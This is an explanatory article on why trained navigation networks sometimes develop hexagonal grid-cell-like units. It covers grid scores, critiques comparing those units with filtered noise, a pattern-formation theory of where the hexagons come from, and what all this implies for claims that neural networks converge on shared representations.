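# Hexagonal codes in trained networks and what they teach about claims that models converge on the same representations

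## What are grid cells, and what would it mean for networks to converge on them?

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire whenever the animal is at one of many locations, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They are in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds into the hippocampus, and neuroscientists think they help the animal know where it is. From 2018 onwards, several groups reported that artificial neural networks trained to track a simulated animal's position develop units with the same hexagonal pattern. Convergence means that separately trained systems end up with the same representation, and it would be striking if a brain and a network did so despite developing so differently. How strongly the hexagonal pattern supports that conclusion depends on what counts as the same representation and on what produced the pattern in the networks.

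### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

Place cells, which were discovered first, are neurons in the hippocampus that fire at one or a few locations and stay mostly quiet elsewhere. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded from a region that sends input to the hippocampus, in rats running around enclosures large enough to reveal any regular firing pattern. In a circular arena two metres across, each of the 45 neurons fired at the corners of equilateral triangles that tiled the whole floor. The distance from one firing field to its six neighbours ranged from 39 to 73 cm between cells but varied by only about 3 cm within a single cell's grid. In a bigger arena, the cells had more fields at the same density. May-Britt and Edvard Moser, two members of the team, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with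 John O'Keefe, who discovered place cells.

Two further experiments in the same paper tested where the lattice comes from. When the experimenters moved a cue card a quarter of the way round the wall, all 24 recorded grids turned with it. When they switched off the lights for half an hour, the grids persisted with the same spacing, although most cells' fields drifted a little. Landmarks therefore fix how the lattice lies on the floor, but something internal generates it. Hafting and colleagues proposed path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements.

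Later evidence has mostly supported them. In their review of twenty years of theory, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) single out an experiment that removed one type of glutamate receptor from the regions behind the hippocampus. The animals lost their grid cells, kept their other spatial cells, and got worse at path integration.

A path integrator holds an encoding g(x) of the current position x, and after a step Δx it must turn that into g(x + Δx). With one place cell per location, the update is easy because the active cell and the step together determine the next cell, but the number of cells limits how much ground the code can cover. Cells that each fire at several unrelated locations can cover more, since there are far more combinations than individual cells. However, the circuit must then learn separately, for every combination, which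 one follows a step north. Dorrell and Whittington explain grid cells, which fire on a lattice, as a way to get both the easy update and the greater coverage. In a group of cells that share one repeating pattern and differ only by a shift, the active cell and the step always determine the same next cell, wherever the animal is.

In a corridor with twelve positions, for example, a place code needs twelve cells. Two rings of cells, one repeating every three positions and the other every four, need only seven in total, because each position activates a different pair. A step to the right moves the activity in each ring along by one cell.

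### Four properties to match

Dorrell and Whittington list four findings that a theory of grid cells should reproduce. The most famous is the hexagonal lattice itself. *Hexagons all the way down*, a theoretical study, uses a standard idealisation in which a grid cell's activity is the sum of three plane waves, like three sets of ripples crossing a pond:

g(x) = cos(k₁·(x − φ)) + cos(k₂·(x − φ)) + cos(k₃·(x − φ))

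The three wave vectors k have equal length and point 60 degrees apart. Their length sets the lattice's spacing, their directions set its orientation, and the phase φ shifts the whole pattern across the floor. The cell fires where the crests of the three waves coincide.

Grid cells also come in modules, which are groups of cells whose patterns are shifted copies of one another. In the formula, cells in the same module have the same k and different φ. Hafting and colleagues found that cells recorded on the same electrode varied by about 2 cm in spacing and less than 2 degrees in orientation, while their phases were spread evenly over all possible shifts.

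One animal has several such modules, each with its own spacing. Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded up to 186 grid cells in a single rat and found that they fell into a few clusters of distinct scale and orientation. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, give the ratio between successive spacings as 1.2 to 1.5. Several modules are useful for the same reason the corridor needed two rings. The activity of a single module repeats, so it cannot distinguish two positions one lattice spacing apart.

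The remaining property is how the code changes as the animal moves. In *Conjunctive Representation of Position, Direction, and Velocity in Entorhinal Cortex*, Sargolini, Fyhn and colleagues (2006) found cells that fire on a hexagonal lattice, but only when the rat faces a particular way. One would expect such conjunctive cells in a continuous attractor network. The internal connections of this kind of circuit hold its activity in a compact bump, which inputs can move. Each ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive partners with the same lattice, one for each heading. Each partner projects back to the grid cell whose lattice is shifted slightly in the partner's preferred direction. When the rat runs east, the east-facing partners are more active and the bump moves east. According to Dorrell and Whittington, connections estimated from spike timing in real tissue match this shifted wiring.

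A model can reproduce the lattice and miss everything else on the list. Pictures of hexagons are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

### The standard experiment and the grid score

Most of the network studies share one design, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe in detail. A program generates random walks in a simulated square arena, 2.2 m on a side. A recurrent network, whose hidden activity at each step feeds into the next, receives the starting position and then only velocities. It is trained to output its current position, encoded either as plain x and y coordinates or as the activity of a few hundred model place cells, each most active around its own location. A network that succeeds must be integrating its velocity, because after the start it receives no other information about where it is.

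The researchers then run the trained network on new walks, divide the arena into small squares, and average each hidden unit's activity over all visits to each square. This gives a rate map for each unit, which they can compare with that of a real neuron. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, a study of simulated agents, uses 5,000 walks of 20 steps and a map of 64 by 64 squares, or about 24 visits per square on average.

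Judging hundreds of maps by eye would be slow and subjective, so researchers compute a grid score. The procedure in *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* is typical:

1. Slide the rate map over a copy of itself and record the correlation at every offset. This gives the autocorrelogram, in which a hexagonal lattice shows up as a central peak with six peaks around it.
2. Mask the central peak and everything far outside the six, leaving a ring.
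3. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated version with the original.
4. Take the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, and subtract the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150.

Written out, with r for the correlation at each angle:

grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

A hexagonal ring of peaks matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but at 30, 90 and 150 degrees its peaks fall into the gaps. Suppose the correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at the first two angles and −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 at the other three. The score is the lower of the first two minus the highest of the other three, or 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. A square lattice scores badly because it matches itself at 90 degrees. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* adds a score for squares, which is the lower of the correlations at 90 and 180 degrees minus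 the highest of those at 45, 135 and 225 degrees.

The score has several weaknesses. Its formula differs between papers, so a threshold from one does not carry over to another. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* subtracts the 90 degree correlation from the 60 degree one and leaves out the other angles, so the example map above would score 0.8 instead of 0.7. A map can also have rotational symmetry without being a repeating lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues found high-scoring units whose maps had triangular symmetry but no periodic pattern, so they treat the number of units above a threshold as an upper bound on the number of grid cells. An irregular map will also sometimes line up with itself at the right angles by chance. The perineuronal nets study guards against this with a null model, scoring randomised spike trains in the same way as the real ones.

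Even a perfect score would establish only the first of the four properties. The score measures each unit separately, so a hundred units could all score highly but have unrelated orientations and so not form a module.

### Four meanings of "the same representation"

Two networks can agree in their single units, when a unit in one has the same rate map as a unit in the other. They can agree in population geometry, when positions that produce similar overall activity in one network also do so in the other, even if their individual units behave differently. They can run the same algorithm, updating their internal state by the same steps. Or they can merely carry the same information, so that position can be recovered from either.

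Take two tiny networks that track a position on a loop with four stops. Each has two units, with these activities:

| Stop | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| West | −1, 1 | −1.41, 0 |
| South | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| East | 1, −1 | 1.41, 0 |

Each unit in network A responds equally at two neighbouring stops, whereas each unit in network B responds most at a single stop, rather like a place cell. Despite this difference, the two networks have the same geometry. In both, neighbouring stops are 2 apart in activity space and opposite stops are 2.83 apart, because B is A rotated by 45 degrees. They also carry the same information. The table doesn't show which algorithm either network uses. A network could move between stops by applying one fixed quarter-turn to its activity, or by using a separate stored rule for each of the eight possible moves, and its activity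 at the four stops would be the same either way. To find out which it does, researchers would have to examine the weights, or disturb the activity and observe what follows.

If two systems match unit by unit, their geometry also matches, and if their geometry matches, they encode the same information. The reverse implications don't hold, and a match at any of these levels doesn't imply that the systems use the same algorithm.

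Real grid cells show the same separation. Because a module's pattern repeats in two directions, its joint activity should lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this by recording six modules in three rats and counting the holes in the cloud of activity patterns. All six had the signature of a torus: one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The team then put the rats on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the regular lattices of individual cells. The population activity still formed a torus, and most cells kept their positions on it. The torus also persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep, when the animal is not moving around. In these recordings, the geometry of the population was more stable than the rate maps of individual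 cells.

Networks with similar grid maps do not necessarily share a mechanism. In the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, networks with different attractor wiring produced maps with similar grid scores and spacing.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that agreement is more likely between populations of neurons than between single units. A task may force any successful network to represent some abstract variable, such as position. But a network can spread that variable over a large number of neurons in many ways, and which one it uses depends on energy costs, cell numbers, evolutionary accident and, in an artificial network, the details of training. Hexagonal units in a trained network would be agreement between single units, which is more demanding, so they need more explanation than a shared ability to report position.

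### Universality and natural abstractions

Whether networks converge matters in practice for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Working out what one unit does, and how its connections make it do so, takes a lot of work. If networks converge, researchers can apply an explanation found in one model to others, instead of repeating much of the work for each new model.

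The best-known version of the idea in the field is the universality hypothesis from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020): "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a unit, or a combination of units, that responds to some recognisable property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, so the claim covers both tuning and mechanism. The evidence came from image classifiers with four different architectures, all of which had units that detect curves and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and they warned that a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated without being the same feature. They thought a proper demonstration would characterise features in several models and then show that the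 same weights connect them. They wrote that the field could at best compile a "periodic table of visual features", and at worst would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is broader and less specific about units. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). Most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away. To predict the rest of a gearbox, one needs a gear's angle of rotation but can ignore its atoms. Wentworth conjectured that such compact summaries exist for most systems, that they are the concepts people already use, and that a wide range of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. If so, an AI system's concepts would correspond to human ones, which would make it much easier to specify what people want from it. The hypothesis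 is about what systems represent, so two systems could share the concept of a tree but encode it in entirely different units. Wentworth presented it as an empirical claim and said the tools to test it did not yet exist.

It is also hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. A critical reply, *Abstractions are not Natural*, describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first acquires the concept "blue", but hardly anyone would count that against the hypothesis, because the difference comes from the sensors. A fair test has to hold the inputs fixed, which is easy in the grid-cell experiments, where a researcher can give a thousand networks the same walks and change one setting at a time.

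## What did the first networks with grid-like units show?

An early attempt to train a recurrent network on the navigation problems that animals face produced no grid cells. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems* (Kanitscheider and Fiete, 2016) describes a network of 256 LSTM units, recurrent units with gates that control what they store, overwrite and pass on. A simulated rat received noisy signals about its speed and turning, and it sensed a wall only when it ran into one. Two output units gave the network's estimate of the rat's x and y coordinates.

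These tasks were harder than the standard one, in which the network is given its starting position. In one task, the rat began at an unknown spot in a familiar room. After about five contacts with the walls, the network's error had fallen sharply, and it performed as well as a particle filter. This statistical method tracked 1,000 candidate positions at once and was given the exact shape of the room. In another task, every trial took place in a new room, and the network's error was only about 50% higher than that of a particle filter that was given the floor plan.

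Some hidden units fired at stable locations that differed from room to room, as place cells do. Kanitscheider and Fiete reported no grid-like responses, though they suggested that further biological constraints, such as forbidding negative activity, might produce them. A network can therefore track position very well without grid cells, so if later networks have hexagonal units, the explanation has to be more specific than the need to track position.

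### Square lattices in square rooms

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Cueva and Wei (2018) described what they believed was the first network to develop grid-like units by learning to navigate. It had 100 recurrently connected units, each with a tanh nonlinearity that kept its activity between −1 and 1. They trained the network to compute an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Neither the inputs nor the target had a pattern that repeated across the floor, so any such pattern in the units had to come from training.

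The training procedure minimised a sum of three terms:

loss = position error + penalty on large input and output weights + penalty on squared activity

Cueva and Wei called the last term a metabolic cost, because firing uses energy in a real brain. They also added random noise to every unit and set the speed to zero for much of the time (90%, for example), so the network had to hold a position in memory despite the noise. Grid-like units appeared only when training included both the noise and the metabolic cost.

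The networks' lattices usually differed from those of rat grid cells, which are hexagonal even in square enclosures. Networks trained in square rooms tended to develop rectangular lattices, and only those trained in triangular or hexagonal rooms came closer to the hexagonal pattern. Cueva and Wei replied that laboratory rats have presumably lived in rooms of several shapes, and proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether they develop square grids.

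They listed other mismatches. The patterns repeated only a few times across the room, the units did not come in several spacings, and the connections did not look like those of a standard attractor network. They described "some" units as grid-like but gave no percentage. But the network also had units resembling other cells of the entorhinal cortex, including border cells, which fire along a wall. The border units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones late, the same order in which the two cell types mature in young rats.

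Cueva and Wei concluded from this that grid cells and neighbouring cell types "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in a recurrent circuit. Their experiments support the narrower claim that noise and an activity penalty can lead such a network to develop periodic maps whose shape depends on the room.

### Hexagons in a layer under dropout

In May 2018 a team from DeepMind and University College London reported hexagonal units in a square arena. The network of Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, worked as follows:

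1. An LSTM with 128 units received the simulated rat's forward speed and its turning rate at each step.
2. Each of 512 linear units took a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs. During training, a technique called dropout silenced a random half of these units at every step.
3. The remaining units predicted the activity of 256 model place cells and 12 head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way.

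The network was trained to output the activity of a population of place cells, whereas Cueva and Wei had trained theirs to output coordinates. After a 15-second walk, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training.

The grid-like units were in the linear layer. Of its 512 units, 129 (25.2%) had a grid score above 0.37. Their spacings fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before. This ratio is at the top of the range for real modules, although a shared spacing is not enough to make a cluster a module. The layer also contained head-direction and border units. When the team retrained the network 100 times, 23% of units were grid-like on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

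Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", but two details in their paper make "generic" hard to accept. First, the grid-like units did not appear without dropout, and they called regularisation "critical". Second, the 100 repetitions used identical settings and changed only the random starting point, including the placement of the model place cells. The repetitions show that the result does not depend on a lucky seed, but they can't show how it depends on the settings, which Schaeffer and colleagues later varied in a large sweep.

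Where the units sit in the network also matters. The linear layer does not feed back into the LSTM, so its units read out a position that the LSTM has already computed, whereas grid cells in a brain are thought to do the integrating themselves. And because each linear unit only adds up the same 128 LSTM outputs, the 512 rate maps are all mixtures of 128 underlying maps and give far fewer than 512 independent chances to find a hexagon.

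### A warm reception

The second half of the paper probably contributed as much to its reputation as the first. Banino and colleagues put the network inside a larger agent that also received camera images, and used rewards to train the agent to find goals in virtual mazes. In one set of mazes, the agent averaged 346.5 points, compared with 261 for a professional human player and 258.8 for a similar agent supplied with place-cell activity. It also took shortcuts through doors that had previously been closed.

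To test whether the grid-like units contributed, Banino and colleagues stored the layer's activity at the goal and then silenced part of that stored code. According to the paper's supplement, silencing the quarter of units with the highest grid scores cut the agent's average to 126.1 points, compared with 152.5 when a random quarter was silenced. High-scoring units therefore mattered more to this agent than others did. The experiment can't establish that their maps were true lattices, because the researchers selected the units by grid score.

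Edvard Moser, one of the discoverers of grid cells, told *Nature* that the paper "came out of the blue". He found it striking that the model "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", as Kwon reported in *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* for *The Scientist*. DeepMind's own account, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, made bolder claims than the paper. It described units that "spontaneously emerged" and "a striking convergence with the neural activity patterns observed in foraging mammals".

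Other neuroscientists in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* were impressed but more careful. Stefan Leutgeb of the University of California, San Diego, thought the team had made a very good case that grid cells could support direct navigation to a goal, but noted that a working model does not prove that animals work the same way. Francesco Savelli of Johns Hopkins University was struck that the cells appeared without anyone programming them, but said it was less clear what an unrealistic system could tell biologists.

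Caswell Barry, one of the paper's lead authors, said in the same article that the team had wanted to combine a network "with an appropriate task so that it would actually develop grid cells". That is a reasonable way to build a model of grid cells, but it is weaker evidence that networks converge on them, since a search for settings that produce hexagons can succeed even if most settings don't. Banino and colleagues wrote in the supplement that they had not designed the experiments to explain how grid cells develop in the brain, but DeepMind's announcement did not include this caveat.

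### The comparison with filtered noise

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) made the first serious check of the hexagons themselves in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They compared the 2018 rate maps with low-pass-filtered noise, which is made by giving every small square of the floor a random value and then blurring the result to remove the fine detail. These noise maps have no lattice and no connection with navigation, yet the distribution of their grid scores was indistinguishable from that of the 2018 units. Even the 25 most grid-like of the 2018 units looked much less regular than real grid cells from two sets of recordings.

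Blurred noise can score well on a test for hexagons. Any rate map is a sum of plane waves, like the three that make up an ideal grid cell's map. Blurring removes the short waves, and there are few very long ones to begin with, so most of the remaining waves have similar wavelengths. They point in all directions and have random strengths, and they add up to a map of rounded bumps with roughly even gaps between them.

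The grid score depends only on the autocorrelogram, which has a simple form on a large floor. If wave j has strength aⱼ and wave vector kⱼ, the map's correlation with itself at offset d is proportional to

C(d) = Σ aⱼ² cos(kⱼ·d)

The phases of the waves have dropped out, leaving only their strengths, lengths and directions. A random mixture with three strong waves about 60 degrees apart gives nearly the same six peaks as a hexagonal lattice, so it gets a high score. A mixture dominated by two waves at right angles looks square. Among several hundred random maps, some will closely resemble each pattern.

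A small arena makes such accidents more likely, because irregularities have less room to average out. A perfect hexagonal lattice with 70 cm spacing has only about 11 firing fields in an arena 2.2 m across, and one with 106 cm spacing has about 5. In the agent that navigated mazes, some units with as few as three fields counted as grid-like. Three fields are too few to show that a pattern repeats, since almost any three form a triangle.

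Banino and colleagues used a reasonable null model. They cut each rate map into its separate fields, moved the fields to random positions, and scored the shuffled map. They set the threshold at 0.37 because only 5% of the shuffled maps scored higher. About 26 of the 512 units should therefore have passed by chance, and 129 passed. But shuffled fields can land right next to each other, whereas the bumps in a smooth map are spaced apart. The comparison therefore shows whether fields are more evenly arranged than they would be if placed at random, which is also true of smooth noise. The 2018 units can score higher than the shuffled maps and still be no more hexagonal than smooth maps tend to be.

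Sorscher and colleagues also removed a wall of the simulated arena and let the simulated rat walk past the old boundary. The activity of the hidden units usually froze at the values it had reached there. Real grid cells keep firing in a spatially informative way when an experimenter removes a wall. A network that had learned a general rule for adding up its movements should also work outside the training arena, so this one had apparently learned something tied to that arena. The 2018 agent did perform well in mazes larger than those it had trained in, but it could also use camera images to correct its estimate of position, so its success doesn't show that it had learned the general rule.

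Sorscher and colleagues proposed a rival network, supported by a theory of pattern formation. It produced much cleaner hexagons when they prevented negative activity and used a centre-surround target. One of their results nevertheless counts in favour of the 2018 model. Its rate maps predicted those of neurons recorded in rats, including neurons with irregular maps, about as well as the rival network's did. But smooth noise was enough on this measure too, since random maps with the same average and spatial correlations as the recordings did just as well.

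### Are grid cells "ubiquitous" in networks?

Li, Deng and Wang (2020) extended the claim in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*. They trained a network without memory to work out its position from a single image, using place cells as the target, and reported grid-like maps. If those maps are grid-like, path integration can't have produced them, because this network never integrates anything.

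Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with images instead of physical space. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to position handwritten digits and photographs of objects on a plane. They then scattered 256 artificial place cells over the plane and trained a network to predict the cells' activity from each image. The activity of the hidden units formed separate spots when plotted on the plane. Li and colleagues acknowledged that these were "non-grid spot-like firing patterns", but still took them as support for the claim that grid cells are a universal representation.

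Having separate spots is a much weaker criterion than a high grid score, and filtered noise meets it easily. Li and colleagues showed example maps but did not include a noise baseline or report how many units qualified. The target also consisted of bumps on the same plane, so we would expect some bumps in the hidden units. The experiment gives no reason to think that networks trained on non-spatial tasks develop grid cells.

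The same paper contains better evidence about the spatial case, which suggests that hexagons do not always emerge. Li and colleagues reran Banino and colleagues' code with two learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and two gradient clipping limits, which cap the error signal behind each step. Hexagons appeared only with the lower learning rate and the stricter limit, both 0.00001, as in the original experiment. At the higher learning rate, four-sided lattices began to appear, and they became widespread when the clipping was also loose.

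## Why does training sometimes produce hexagons?

Hexagonal lattices can arise in a network that never tracks movement. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* by feeding the activity of 625 simulated place cells into one output unit. They used a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. Such a rule finds the input's first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation. Plotted at the place cells' locations, the weights formed a square lattice when they could take either sign and a hexagonal one when they could not fall below zero. Across about 1,500 simulations, this constraint raised the average grid score from 0.30 to 1.07 and lowered the average score for squares from 0.73 to 0.07.

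The constraint produced hexagons when each input also averaged to zero, for example because a ring of suppression around a place cell's bump of activity cancelled out the bump. It produced no hexagons with plain Gaussian place cells, whose activity is a simple bump without the ring.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that the same two conditions mattered in recurrent networks. They trained a single-layer network like Dordek and colleagues', a simple recurrent network, and a version of the 2018 LSTM design. With broad Gaussian place cells, all three developed square lattices. With centre-surround place cells, which are excited near one location and suppressed in a ring around it, the patterns were irregular. They became hexagonal when the researchers also prevented negative values. Because such different networks behaved alike, Sorscher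 and colleagues looked for a smaller problem that all of them have to solve, and solved it mathematically.

### From the target to a growth equation

The shared problem is to produce the target from the hidden units' rate maps through one layer of weights. Divide the floor into small squares and write everything as matrices. Each column of P is the map that one output unit should have, each column of G is the map of one hidden unit, and W holds the weights from hidden units to outputs. The network's output is GW, and its squared error is

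E = ‖P − GW‖²

The derivation then has three steps:

1. Solve for the weights. For any fixed G, the best readout is the least-squares solution, W = (GᵀG)⁻¹GᵀP. Substituting it leaves an error that depends only on G.
2. Make the hidden maps orthonormal, so that GᵀG = I. Each map then has length one, and multiplying any two maps together and summing over the floor gives zero. Without further constraints this costs nothing, because the readout can undo any reversible mixing of the maps. Minimising the error now amounts to maximising Tr(GᵀΣG), where Σ = PPᵀ/n is the target's spatial correlation matrix and n is the number of output units.
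3. Follow the gradient of that quantity. Up to a constant that only sets the speed of learning, this gives dG/dt = ΣG − λG, where the λ term keeps the total activity fixed.

For a single hidden unit with map g, the quantity in step 2 is gᵀΣg, which is the average squared overlap between g and the target maps. A hidden unit is therefore most useful when its map overlaps strongly with many target maps. The sign of the overlap doesn't matter, because a readout weight can be negative.

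Each entry of Σ measures how similar the target activity is at two places. Activity at one place raises activity at the other if the entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. Small irregularities in a random starting map can then grow into a large-scale pattern, much as spots or stripes form in some chemical reactions.

The fastest-growing patterns are eigenvectors of Σ, meaning patterns that Σ rescales without changing their shape. If Σ multiplies a pattern by s, the pattern's strength changes as exp((s − λ)t), so a small difference in s soon makes one pattern much stronger than another. For example, if two patterns start equally strong and Σ multiplies one by 1 and the other by 0.9, then by time 50 the first is e⁵, or about 150, times as strong as the second.

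### Why a centre-surround target gives a regular spacing

Suppose that Σ is translation-invariant, so that the similarity of two places depends only on the displacement between them. This is roughly true when many identical target units cover the floor evenly. Every place then combines the activity around it in the same way. A plane wave that goes in comes out as the same wave, only stronger or weaker, so plane waves are the eigenvectors. The growth rate of a wave with wave vector k is set by

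s(k) = |p̂(k)|²

where p̂ is the Fourier transform of a single target unit's map. This number is the target's power at k, and it is large when the wave overlaps strongly with the target map.

A Gaussian bump is positive everywhere, so it overlaps most with a map that is constant across the floor. A wave overlaps less because its crests and troughs partly cancel under the bump, and shorter waves cancel more completely. Power is therefore highest at zero frequency (k = 0) and falls as frequency increases. The constant map at k = 0 has no fields, so it cannot form a lattice.

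A centre-surround map overlaps most with a wave of intermediate length that has a crest on the centre and troughs on the surround. It overlaps poorly with a constant, because its excited centre and suppressed surround cancel, and with very short waves, because several crests and troughs fit inside the centre. The wave's direction makes no difference, because the map looks the same from every side. In a plot of the map's power against wave vector, the maximum is therefore a ring around zero.

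The ring fixes the wavelength but not the pattern. One wave from the ring gives stripes, two at right angles give a square lattice, and many chosen at random give an irregular pattern like the filtered noise that resembled the 2018 units. All of these patterns reconstruct the target equally well, so something else must lead to hexagons.

### Why nonnegative activity favours three waves

Sorscher and colleagues add a penalty on negative activity and expand it in powers of g. The cubic term is the lowest-order term that affects which pattern on the ring is best. It depends on the average of g³ over the floor. Expanding g³ gives products of three waves, and each product averages to zero unless its three wave vectors add up to zero.

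Three vectors of equal length can add up to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart. Opposite vectors describe the same wave, so these are also the three waves 60 degrees apart in the standard formula for a grid cell. The penalty also fixes their relative phases, so the crests coincide and form peaks. With the opposite phases, the map would have deep holes where the firing fields should be.

Dordek and colleagues had a different explanation, which Dorrell and Whittington summarise as hexagons being an efficient way to make the code positive. A sum of waves dips below zero, and the simplest way to raise it is to add a constant. But a constant doesn't help match a target that averages zero, so the activity it adds is wasted. The following table shows the calculation for waves of height 1. Each wave has an average squared activity of 0.5, and a constant c adds c².

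| Pattern | Waves | Constant needed | Share of squared activity in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Square lattice | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Hexagonal lattice | 3 | 1.5 | 40% |

The hexagonal map contains more waves than the square one but needs a smaller constant, because its three waves never reach their lowest points together. Their sum rises to 3 but falls only to −1.5.

The cubic-term argument assumes a very weak penalty, while the efficiency argument applies when activity cannot be negative, as with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero. The cubic-term argument also covers some networks whose activity can be negative. Tanh gives no cubic term because it treats a map and its negative alike, but shifting it even slightly can produce one. Nonnegativity is therefore one way to favour hexagons, but the theory allows others.

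Dordek and colleagues constrained the weights, whereas later groups mostly constrained the activity. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2023 that this difference matters little to the theory, because solving for the best activity instead of the best weights still gives an equation of the same form for the weights.

### A worked example

Take a target that is a difference of Gaussians, with a centre of width 0.12 m and a surround of width 0.24 m:

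p(r) = a·exp(−r² / (2 × 0.12²)) − b·exp(−r² / (2 × 0.24²))

On a two-dimensional floor, its Fourier transform is

p̂(k) = A·exp(−0.0072k²) − B·exp(−0.0288k²)

Here A and B are the integrals of the two Gaussians over the floor. If they are equal, excitation and suppression balance exactly and the power at k = 0 is zero. The peak is where the slope of p̂ vanishes:

0.0144·exp(−0.0072k²) = 0.0576·exp(−0.0288k²)

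exp(0.0216k²) = 4

k = √(ln 4 / 0.0216) ≈ 8.0 radians per metre

The wavelength is 2π/k, or about 0.78 m. In a hexagonal lattice this is the distance between neighbouring rows of fields. Neighbouring fields are 2/√3 times as far apart as the rows, because the distance between fields is the side of an equilateral triangle and the distance between rows is its height. The predicted field spacing is therefore 0.91 m, which leaves room for about seven fields in the standard 2.2 m arena.

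If the two Gaussians keep their widths but have equal heights instead of equal integrals, they cancel exactly at the centre, and the wide Gaussian is larger everywhere else. The map therefore has a ring of suppression but no excited centre. The power at zero frequency is about 100 times the power of the best wave, and the theory predicts no lattice.

With these widths, the ring has the largest power only when the narrow Gaussian is between about 2.8 and 16 times as tall as the wide one. The two Gaussians have equal integrals at a ratio of 4. As the ratio rises, the ring shrinks and the lattice becomes too coarse for the room. At a ratio of 8, the predicted spacing is already 1.28 m.

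The target that Sorscher and colleagues used in 2023, a difference of softmaxes, comes close to the balanced case automatically. A softmax divides each bump by the total across all output units, so the narrow bumps add up to one at every location, as do the wide bumps, and their difference adds up to zero. The resulting correlation matrix is very similar to that of a difference of Gaussians, although the ring can have a somewhat different radius.

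Doubling both widths doubles the lattice spacing, since no other length enters the calculation. In simulations by Dordek and colleagues, the spacing likewise grew linearly with the place cells' width, by about 7.5 units per unit of width, which is nearly the ratio in the worked example. In this theory, the researcher therefore sets the lattice spacing by choosing the target.

### How the room changes the answer

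So far the floor has been unlimited, but many of the calculations use a square box with periodic boundaries, where anything leaving one side comes back on the opposite side. Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles across the box fit.

Sorscher and colleagues attribute the square lattices from Gaussian targets to the longest waves that fit between the walls. Each of these waves completes one cycle along one wall or the other, and they are at right angles, so together they make a square. But the constant map has more power than either wave. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) point out in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that a single hidden unit should therefore have no lattice at all. Squares become possible with several orthonormal units, because only one of them can be constant.

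The box also affects the worked example. In a periodic box 2.2 m wide, a wave on the ring would complete 2.8 cycles. The closest waves that fit run along the two diagonals, at right angles to each other, and would form a square lattice. The best set of three waves that adds up to zero forms a slightly distorted hexagonal lattice, and two of those waves have about 5% less power. With a very weak penalty on negative activity, the network would favor the square lattice. If negative activity is impossible, the hexagon's greater efficiency easily makes up for the lost power. The prediction of hexagons in a small room therefore depends on both the ring and how strictly the network enforces nonnegativity.

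A box can even create apparent modules. The wave vectors that fit in it have lengths in the ratios 1, 1.41, 2, 2.24 and 2.83, so some neighbouring spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4, much as in animals. Dordek and colleagues reported this ratio between their first two modules and noted that it agreed with experiments. Sorscher and colleagues also found it in simulations, but traced it to the square periodic box and doubted that it explains real modules.

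### What the theory assumes

The eigenvectors are waves because the theory assumes translation invariance. In a real room, this assumption fails near the walls, where target units have neighbours on only one side, though Sorscher and colleagues find that plane waves are still a good approximation. Translation invariance also requires target units to have similar shapes and cover the room evenly. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues judge this unlikely for real place cells in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023).

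The theory simplifies training by assuming a fast readout, which keeps W at its best value for the current hidden maps. In a real network, gradient descent changes all the weights at once. The theory also uses squared error, whereas the 2023 networks minimised cross-entropy. Simulations of the reduced problem gave similar results with both error measures.

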